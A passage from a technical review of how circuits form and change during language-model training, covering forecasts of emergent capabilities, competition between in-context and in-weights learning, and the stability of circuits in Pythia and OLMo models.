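The timing was therefore consistent in the smaller models but much less so in the largest, even excluding two outlier runs. In those runs, the loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. Their weights had entered the third state too early, long before the test scores got worse, and never reached the fourth. These states describe the weights as a whole, so a change of state doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has formed.

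Individual capabilities vary more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Pythia models on single prompts and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. On a prompt that required completing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, though the timing differed considerably between seeds.

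These results are compatible with the stable averages in *PolyPythias*, because two runs can answer the same share of questions correctly without getting the same ones right. The runs in that study agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what the models lacked just before they succeeded. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the previous one, which restored most of the probability of the correct answer. This suggests that the rest of the network needed little further change. However, they chose the heads with the largest effect on the same prompt, so the result may overstate how well the patterns explain the change in general. In the matrix task of Gopalani and colleagues, by contrast, inserting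 fully learned attention during the plateau did not help.

### Can researchers predict the timing in advance?

Most evidence for early warning signs, including progress measures and the local learning coefficient, comes from capabilities that had already appeared. Van der Wal and colleagues could explain almost all the variation in the 410-million-parameter models' final performance from the sequence of states, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict it reliably.

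Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when larger models would start to do better than chance on a test, using only models that could not yet do so. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, lets a weaker model succeed. With more examples, the improvement begins at a higher pretraining loss, which means in a less capable model. The method has three steps:

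1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data, D.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss E at which performance starts to rise.
3. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve, which they call an emergence law, has the form

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. Snell and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four tests.

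They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU (exam questions), the earliest models to succeed had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model that the forecast required. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and 2.3 and 1.9 on two other tests.

These tests were retrospective, because the larger models already existed and had passed the point of emergence. Snell and colleagues also compared different versions of their formula on the same four tests, so it could be less accurate on a new one. An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in terms of model size. For difficult programming problems, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many.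 They had no model of that size to check the forecast.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning shifts the point of emergence. It could make a circuit form faster or bring out one that pretraining has already built. The answer matters for forecasting, since the method may fail for a capability that short fine-tuning can't produce.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made advance forecasts, though only for small models and a known circuit. Howe trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial language with 30 seeds. The runs learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and a previous-token head reached a set threshold 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. The runs reached this threshold in almost the same order as they learned to copy. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

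Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before training new models. For a wider model with less repetition in its data, copying began within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs. For a different artificial language, it did so in nine of ten. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the warning and the start of copying, so the fixed delay did not hold in general. Across 80 runs, however, the warning usually came about 84 per cent of the way to the start of copying. If the warning comes at step 5,000, copying should begin at about step 5,900. A forecast based on this proportion was correct in all five runs at another new learning rate.

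A useful rule must also give no warning when the model will not acquire the capability. Howe tested the rule on models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and it raised no false alarms. But in a language where the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition, as it does in natural language, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring some early copying as well as a previous-token head removed the false alarms, and the combined rule gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in the runs that did learn to copy.

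Howe's work on grokking shows why it matters to fix a forecasting test in advance. A signal that required no knowledge of the task had seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but when Howe fixed the test before new runs, the signal raised false alarms. The successful forecasts of copying relied on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out in finished models, so the same approach can't forecast a capability whose circuit nobody has identified.

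## When several circuits could solve a task, which one forms?

Suppose a model has to label handwritten characters, and the correct label for one of them is always 24. Before each question, the model sees several characters with their labels, including another drawing of the same character with the label 24. It can find the matching drawing and copy its label (in-context learning), or store the link between the character and 24 in its weights (in-weights learning). Both strategies give the right answer on every training example, so we can't tell from the training loss which one the model uses. Which strategy it learns depends on the statistics of the data and on the starting weights, and the model may later switch from the strategy it learned first to another.

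### Data that favour reading the context

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this question in a 12-layer transformer in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 people's drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images followed by a query image, whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training.

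In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight characters in the context. A second character did too, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. The remaining sequences contained random characters, so the context rarely helped. Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with new characters, assigning them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters, leaving the query's character out of the context.

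A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies, had the same effect. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of appearances per character.

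More varied drawings had the same effect, which surprised the researchers. Variation makes drawings harder to match and their labels harder to memorise, but it hindered memorising more than matching. In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence. Memorisation then only narrows the answer to a few labels, and the model needs the context to tell which one applies.

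Models usually learned one strategy at the expense of the other. An exception occurred when character frequencies were uneven, with the k-th most common character appearing in proportion to k^−α. At α = 1, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, a model memorised the ten most common characters, but never the rare ones, and still used the context for new characters. With 1,600 characters, the ten most common would make up about 37 per cent of all appearances. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data, so the architecture also mattered.

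### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy rose and then fell, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. In-context learning would still have worked, because the context always contained the answer.

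Adding layers did not reliably prevent the decline. More characters and moderately uneven frequencies (α = 1) each slowed it, but with α = 2 the model never learned in context. In-context learning also rose and fell when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models.

Singh and colleagues suggest that training abandons in-context learning for memory, even though in-context learning works, because softmax never puts all the attention on the matching item. The wrong labels therefore always affect the output slightly, and memory avoids this small error. They did not test this idea, but they found signs that the two strategies compete for space in the network. A wider residual stream raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. When they trained models on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped memory but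 not in-context learning. The wider models therefore probably kept in-context learning for longer because it had less competition, not because width improves it directly.

A penalty on squared weights stopped the decline of in-context learning throughout training, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the in-context circuit can solve the task with smaller weights. In grokking, similar pressure moves a network from memorising to a general algorithm, but here the network trained without that pressure moved from in-context learning to in-weights learning.

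These models learned only to label items, so the results don't show that language models lose in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite a related finding by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it.

### The strategy that replaces it

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each input contained two labeled characters, followed by a query from one of the same two classes. The 12,800 classes had fixed labels.

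They tested the network on sequences where different strategies give different answers. Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training, and Y always has 25. The query is X. Z and W are other characters, and a dash means the strategy can only guess.

| Context | Match the images | Remember the label | Remember, but choose only from labels in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
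| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24 | – |
| Z 24, W 31 | – | 24 | 24 |
| Z 30, W 31 | – | 24 | – |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

Late in training, the network did very well when the correct label appeared next to the wrong character, but barely beat chance when that label was absent. It had therefore learned the hybrid strategy in the last column, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could use both in-context learning and the hybrid. When the two labels were swapped, it at first gave the label shown in the context and later gave the memorized one.

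Both strategies use nearly the same second layer. During in-context learning, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, in which the second layer compares the query with the images that previous-token heads have copied. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own positions instead. Singh and colleagues think these heads then convert each label into something like a typical image of its class, though they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads could then go on making the same comparison, using these learned images instead of copied ones.

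Their evidence for the shared layer comes from combining weights from different checkpoints. They replaced the second layer and output weights in every earlier checkpoint with those from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the modified networks behaved almost like the originals, and in-context learning still rose and fell. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the other weights from later ones, the behaviour no longer changed. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer.

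### Help and competition between the strategies

To test whether the hybrid helps in-context learning form, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with freshly shuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve. The new network got stuck on a long plateau, whereas in-context learning had appeared quickly on the original data, where the network could also use memory. When they gave the new network the second-layer weights from the end of the original run, it also learned quickly.

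That second layer had once been part of the in-context circuit, which might explain why it helped. To test this, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and took its second layer from various checkpoints. Layers from between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. Learning the hybrid can therefore temporarily produce a component that in-context learning needs.

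Singh and colleagues also found evidence of competition in the same run. When they continued training from its early checkpoints on the original data, in-context learning appeared and then faded. It never appeared when they started from later checkpoints, where the hybrid was fully formed.

They summarise these effects in a toy loss. With single numbers in place of their vectors, it is

L = [(1 − abc)² + 0.1] (1 − dbc)² + 0.1a²d²

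Here *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer, *a* for the first layer's in-context role and *d* for its hybrid role. The final term penalises having both roles at once. If only in-context learning has formed (a = b = c = 1, d = 0), the loss is 0.1. Raising *d* to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.05, and the penalty then starts to push *a* down. The loss reaches zero when *d* is 1 and *a* is 0. In the full model, *d* is a longer vector than *a* and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning appears first.

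The toy model uses the 0.1 in the square brackets to assume that the hybrid is slightly better in the end, but does not explain why. Without this advantage, the faster strategy should last. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning might be at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings. When they changed the data so that the context contained exactly the same drawing as the query, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with MLPs.

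### Why symmetry confines training

With so many weights, it is hard to calculate how circuits affect each other's growth. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, show that a few coordinates are enough for a broad family of tasks. In these block-list tasks, the model reads a list of short blocks of tokens and has to predict the next token of the final block:

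- Ordinary induction: [a b] [c d] [a] → b
- Two-hop induction: [a b] [b c] [a] → c
- Matching two tokens: [a b c] [d b e] [a b] → c

Some tokens are common and have a usual partner, as "Alan" might have "Turing". Rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. Each block also has a random position, as if unrelated text separated the blocks.

Consider a vocabulary of two pairs, Alan–Turing and Marie–Curie, and a matrix of 16 weights, one for every ordered pair of tokens. Suppose that exchanging the two pairs, or the two members of either pair, doesn't change the probability of any sequence. If these exchanges also leave the current weights unchanged, the average gradient is the same for the Alan–Turing and Marie–Curie weights. The matrix can then have only three different values: one for a token with itself, one for a token with its partner, and one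 for unrelated tokens. If we subtract the average token vector from each token vector, the last of these drops out, so two numbers are enough for a vocabulary of any size.

The same argument applies to positions. Distances between blocks carry no information, so when blocks are two tokens long, an attention head can learn to attend only to the same position or the previous one.

Weights with this structure form an invariant manifold, a set that training never leaves if it starts there. Musat and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with exact average gradients. The earlier proof that training has only 19 available directions covered one task and a start at zero, while the new one covers the whole family of tasks and any start on the manifold. They do not prove that the manifold is attractive, meaning that runs starting elsewhere move towards it, but in their experiments the weights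 did become aligned with it during training.

The proof also assumes that token and position vectors are orthogonal and that each head writes to its own fixed subspace. Musat and colleagues only sketch an extension to heads that learn where to write. They argue that the proof can include MLPs if their weights have a matching structure.

### What the coordinates mean

Each coordinate is the strength of one simple action. For a two-layer model with one head per layer and blocks of two tokens, there are 28:

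- The first layer has 4, because the head can look for the same token, its partner, the same position or the previous one.
- The second layer has 16. It has the same four actions, but the query and the key can each use either the original input or what the first head retrieved.
- The output has 8. It can name a token or its partner, and take that token from the original input, from either head, or from a chain of both.

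In an experiment with 16 common and 64 rare tokens, only four coordinates grew appreciably. Three of them, α (previous-token attention), β (matching) and γ (output), form an induction head, as in the earlier three-parameter model. The fourth, δ, bypasses attention and outputs the usual partner of the current token. Musat and colleagues checked these roles by removing everything else from the trained model.

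| Coordinates kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole model | 77% | 22% |
| α, β, γ, δ | 76% | 14% |
| α, β, γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ | 1% | 99% |
| any two of α, β, γ | 0–5% | 0–6% |

The memory circuit works almost perfectly alone but poorly in the whole model. The in-weights test leaves the correct pair out of the context, so the induction head probably pushes the model toward wrong answers. Training only the four coordinates from the start followed much the same course as training all the weights.

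### How data statistics shift the balance

In this experiment δ grew first, since memory needs only one coordinate and there were few pairs to learn. Once it is large, the model already predicts many tokens correctly, and these no longer give the induction head a useful gradient. Let r be the share of queries that are rare tokens, and v the share of common queries whose next token is not the usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that the induction head's gradient is approximately

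(r + (1 − r)v) × its gradient without the memory circuit

If 10 per cent of queries are rare and 20 per cent of the common ones have an unusual continuation, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If there are no rare queries and no unusual continuations, the factor is zero. By another theorem, the gradient is about b times as large if the relevant block appears b times in a long context.

These results give a mathematical reason for three of Chan and colleagues' findings, that rare classes, changing labels and burstiness favour in-context learning. But they describe the gradient at a given point, not how long a circuit takes to form. They also assume a large vocabulary and a memory circuit that is already strong. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning came first, probably because 12,800 classes with varied drawings take a long time to memorise. The theorems don't explain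 why it later disappeared, because a weak gradient would slow the growth of an induction head but wouldn't remove one that had already formed.

### Three induction heads in one network

When several circuits carry out the same algorithm, data statistics can't determine which one forms. For example, a transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such networks entirely on rare tokens, so that memory was useless. They plotted the full training run for each of 12 seeds, using seven coordinates that together make up the three circuits.

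They then used several thousand seeds to map which starting points lead to which circuit. They varied the starting strength of two matching coordinates, one from the 1–2 circuit and one from the 2–3 circuit, and set the rest to zero. To identify which circuit had formed, they kept one circuit at a time in the trained network and chose the one that gave the lowest loss.

Which circuit forms seems to depend on more than the starting strength of its own parts. The 2–3 circuit tended to form when its own parts started strong. But the 1–3 circuit benefited from a strong start for the 1–2 circuit's matching coordinate, which it doesn't use, and the 1–2 circuit seemed to need a strong start for both coordinates. Musat and colleagues suggest that strengthening the 2–3 circuit holds back the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to form. The 12 plotted runs appear to fit this explanation, but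 no experiment tested it by suppressing one of the circuits during training.

The boundaries around the 2–3 circuit's region were very sharp, so a tiny change in the starting weights could change which circuit formed. The boundary between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was more gradual. Those two circuits both use the first layer to attend to the previous token, so they can help each other form, whereas the 2–3 circuit does this in the second layer. But sharing a part doesn't always make the boundary gradual, since the 1–3 and 2–3 circuits share an output coordinate and the boundary between them was still sharp.

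For this map, training could change only the seven coordinates, and every run started on the manifold. The map shows that small initial differences can determine which circuit forms, but it can't predict which one will form in a language model, because an ordinary network starts with random values in all its weights.

### Detecting circuits with the coordinates

The coordinates can also help researchers find a circuit after training. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer networks on two-hop induction and described each network's weights with 1,428 coordinates. They then removed coordinates one by one, always choosing one whose removal did little damage, and stopped when any further removal would have raised the loss above a set limit.

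Seven coordinates remained in the first network and reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 for the full network. Five remained in the second and reached 84 per cent, compared with 91. Each circuit contained four coordinates that a textbook version of the algorithm would need. These four used layers 1, 3 and 4 and the output in the first network, and layers 1, 2 and 3 and the output in the second. Removing the three extra coordinates from the first circuit cut its accuracy to 59 per cent, and removing the one extra coordinate from the second cut its accuracy to 72 per cent. A researcher who kept only the textbook parts would therefore have missed much of how these networks work. But the method depends on knowing the symmetries of the task, and nobody has a comparable list of coordinates for natural text.

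### Equal test scores, different rules

Users may never notice which of two circuits formed if both carry out the same algorithm, but the difference matters when the circuits follow different rules that agree on the test data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was correctly nested, while every invalid string failed both conditions. A model could therefore learn to count the parentheses or to check the nesting.

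All the models scored at least 99 per cent on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(()", which has three of each parenthesis but is not correctly nested. Most models approximately followed one of the two rules. A smaller group classified these strings by their first symbol alone, although that rule would have failed on the ordinary test.

No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay favoured the nesting rule in two-layer models and the counting rule in the others. The seed could also change which rule a two- or three-layer model learned.

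Li and colleagues tested whether a model's attention on ordinary strings could predict which rule it would follow on the unfamiliar ones. A string is incorrectly nested if, at some point, it has had more closing than opening parentheses, as "())(()" has by the third symbol. The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated such positions from the rest. Models with at least one of these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Checking for these heads improved predictions even when they already knew the model's size and training settings.

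They found a similar link in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same question here as moving the main clause's auxiliary, but the two rules give different results in some other sentences. Models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary usually moved that auxiliary in new kinds of sentence too.

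A head's presence can predict which rule a model follows even when the head doesn't help carry out that rule. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention in the parenthesis models with uniform attention. Models with heads that consistently attended to the violations became less accurate on the unfamiliar strings. Models with a more common type of head, which switched between violations and other positions depending on how the string ended, became more accurate, so those heads had been interfering with the rule their presence predicted. In the question models, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect.

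*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many different attention patterns can achieve nearly optimal loss on parenthesis tasks, which is another reason not to read an algorithm directly from attention. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their predictions across hundreds of models, but they needed to know the candidate rules in advance. Ablation on ordinary strings would not have been a good substitute, because making attention uniform lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6 per cent on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings.

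## Does the circuit stay the same once the behaviour is learned?

A model's score on a task can level off while the circuit behind it keeps changing. We can ask separately whether the behaviour, the algorithm and the components stay the same. Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The behaviour is that the model prefers "are" to "is". The algorithm is the steps that produce this preference, such as registering that "keys" is plural, passing this to the last word, and making plural verbs more likely. The components are the attention heads and neurons (individual units in an MLP) that carry out those steps. In the language models that researchers have followed through pretraining, simple behaviours mostly last, but the components often change. There is less evidence on whether the algorithms change.

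### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits throughout the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that small models can learn:

- **Indirect object identification:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should lead to "Mary".
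- **Greater-than:** "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should lead to a number above 32.
- **Gendered pronouns:** "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should lead to "he".
- **Subject-verb agreement:** the verb should match its subject, as in the example above.

The circuit for each model, task and checkpoint was the smallest one found that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside it received values from an altered prompt.

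Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely got much worse. The attention heads responsible for the task appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes.

| Head type | What it does | Tokens seen when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | continues repeated patterns | soon after 2 billion |
| Successor | raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | about the same time |
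| Name-mover | attends to the correct name and copies it | 2–8 billion |
| Copy-suppression | lowers a token that has already appeared and that the model is about to repeat | 2–8 billion |

Some heads lost these roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it over. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

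To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues examined indirect object identification, the task whose circuit researchers understood best. In the finished models it has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current token) detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-movers away from "John", the subject.
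3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads push "John" down.

They measured each step with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a changed value travel along only one chosen route. For each step they calculated

share explained = effect of the recognised heads / effect of all heads that feed into the step

For step 2, this share compares the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name-movers with the effect of all heads that feed the name-movers. The researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so the share could stay high even if different heads had taken over the roles. If the model had switched to another method, unrecognised heads would have accounted for more of the effect, and the share would have dropped.

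Once all the head types were present, the shares held steady in every model tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were above 70 per cent for step 3 and generally above 50 per cent for the other steps.

This is good evidence that the broad algorithm lasted, but the test is coarse. For some steps, heads of no known type produced a large part of the effect. For step 1, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count as recognised. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model also had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models did, so "the same algorithm" allows some variation. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may well show different trends.

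### Subject-verb agreement in eleven training runs

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed one behaviour more closely, in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model got a pair right only if it preferred the correct verb for both prompts.

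At step 512 the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9 per cent, but it fell to 91.7 per cent by the end. Pythia-1B fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent, and its remaining errors came from sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues can't explain the decline. But the average preference for the correct verb was slightly stronger at the end than at step 2,000, so the behaviour was broadly stable.

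To measure how much a component contributes, they start from the agreement gap. Let b be the original sentence and s the version with the other subject number. For any input x, the gap is

G(x) = average of log [p(verb for b | x) / p(verb for s | x)]

It is positive on b and negative on s when the model behaves correctly. They then define

necessity = (G(b) − G_ablated) / G(b)

sufficiency = (G(b) − G_swapped) / (G(b) − G(s))

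G_ablated is the gap on b after replacing the component's activations with their average, and G_swapped is the gap on b after replacing them with the values from s. Suppose the gap is 4 on b and −4 on s. If ablation leaves a gap of 1, the component is 75 per cent necessary. If swapping takes the gap to −2, it is 75 per cent sufficient. A "sufficient" component may still rely on the rest of the network, which keeps running and can pass on the swapped information.

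The table tracks the three main heads of Pythia-1B. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15, and each score is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The head that accounted for half the behaviour at step 5,000 contributed almost nothing by the end of training. The model shifted to another route over many thousands of steps, and at step 8,000 it was using both.

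In all eleven runs, Pythia-1B and the ten smaller ones, the set of three highest-scoring heads at step 2,000 differed from the set at the end of training. The top head changed in Pythia-1B and in six of the ten smaller runs. Two of those six had loss spikes. Among the eight smaller runs without spikes, the top head changed in four.

### Fewer neurons, until something goes wrong

Yao and colleagues also ranked the neurons at the subject's position by their estimated contribution and counted how many of the top-ranked ones were needed to form a set that was at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. The third column gives the median count across the eight seeds without loss spikes.

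| Step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-410M, eight seeds | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 491 | 446 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 35 | 349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 30 | 255 |

Most of the shrinking happened by step 18,000, well after the models had learned agreement. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between. Some sets also grew again without a loss spike, as in Pythia-1B.

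In seeds 3 and 4, the two outliers from the *PolyPythias* runs, the neuron sets expanded sharply at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, exactly when training went wrong. In seed 3, performance on agreement did not drop, but none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end. Testing only the behaviour would not have revealed this change. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, but training ended before the new set could shrink. Only one of its 35 earlier neurons was in the final set.

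In Pythia-1B, by contrast, many of the same neurons stayed in use while the heads changed. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still there at the end. Path patching showed that neurons before the heads gradually shifted from feeding L15 H7 to L13 H7.

Besides using a different head, the new route worked slightly differently. The early heads read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. L13 H7 did so too at first, but by the end about a third of the signal it read came from the preposition's position. Some other component must have moved the information there first, a step that the early route did not have.

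### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit by hand. It contains L13 H7 and 18 neurons:

- Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
- L13 H7 carries the information to the last word.
- Eight neurons there act on the choice of verb. Three support the correct verb and five oppose it.

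Ablating the whole circuit cut the agreement gap by 78 per cent, from 3.48 to 0.76. Swapping in values from the other sentence took the gap to −2.29, 83 per cent of the way to a full reversal. Ablating and swapping the head together with all the MLPs in the same layers and positions had only slightly larger effects, 83 and 88 per cent, although this larger set contains about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. A single direction within the head carried essentially all of the head's effect.

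The circuit also worked on sentence types that were not used to select it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient. Sufficiency fell to 42 per cent when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that act on the verb may be specific to positions right after a noun.

The circuit isn't the model's complete mechanism for agreement. It leaves out L15 H2, which still carried some of the signal, and the neurons at the preposition. It also leaves out the first MLP, which may initially compute the noun's number. Choosing the circuit's components involved several judgement calls, and another circuit might be smaller or explain more.

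We also can't compare its 18 neurons directly with the hundreds at step 2,000, because the researchers built no such circuit for that checkpoint. For a fairer comparison, we can use a measurement they made the same way at both points. They measured how much necessity a pool of 1,024 neurons added to that of the main heads, and how much of this gain came from the top 16 alone. The top 16's share rose from 12 per cent at step 2,000 to 52 per cent at the end, so the computation did become more concentrated.

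Why it did so is unknown. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the first circuit forms partly by chance from features that happen to help, and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The order of events fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit a later circuit that developed independently and took over. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to suppress L15 H7 from the start of training and see whether, and when, L13 H7 still comes to perform the task.

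### Recalling facts in OLMo-7B

A circuit can also grow after a model has learned its task. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts, with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". They used 40 checkpoints saved between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, plus the finished model at 2.7 trillion. For each one, they traced back from the predicted token through the connections that contributed more than a set amount. This method needs little enough compute to run on many checkpoints of a large model, but it measures what a component contributed, not what would happen without it.

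They gave each head the broadest role it qualified for. General heads contributed throughout the sentences, relation heads to the answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals, and fact-specific heads to a single answer. (A fourth role, for subjects and answers together, was rare among heads.)

| Heads | First checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
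| Fact-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

The model first reached 80 per cent accuracy at step 25,000 on facts whose answers were mostly places, and at step 70,000 on facts whose answers were people's names. The number of active heads kept rising through a training run of more than 650,000 steps. This is compatible with the shrinking agreement circuit because Hakimi and colleagues counted every head that contributed noticeably to any of 160 facts, whereas the agreement study looked for the smallest set of neurons that controlled one choice.

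General heads changed least, and fact-specific heads changed most. The fact-specific heads at the last of the 40 checkpoints had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the finished model, where overlap is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. But nearly 1.9 trillion tokens, more than two-thirds of training, separate that checkpoint from the finished model, so the low overlap does not show that the group changed quickly. The fixed thresholds may also exaggerate the change. A head whose general score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 leaves the fact-specific group, even if its contribution to that fact is the same as before.

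MLPs seemed more stable than heads, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of their method. They used a much higher threshold for MLPs, and each MLP combines thousands of neurons, so it is likely to contribute to almost every behaviour. The neurons behind a particular behaviour can still change even when the MLP as a whole looks stable.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

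A head can also exchange one function for another. A function vector head is a head whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", its output might stand for something like "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified such heads in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for the same task.
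2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output with the average and measure how far the correct answer recovers.

In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 per cent of function vector heads and the top 2 per cent of induction heads had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

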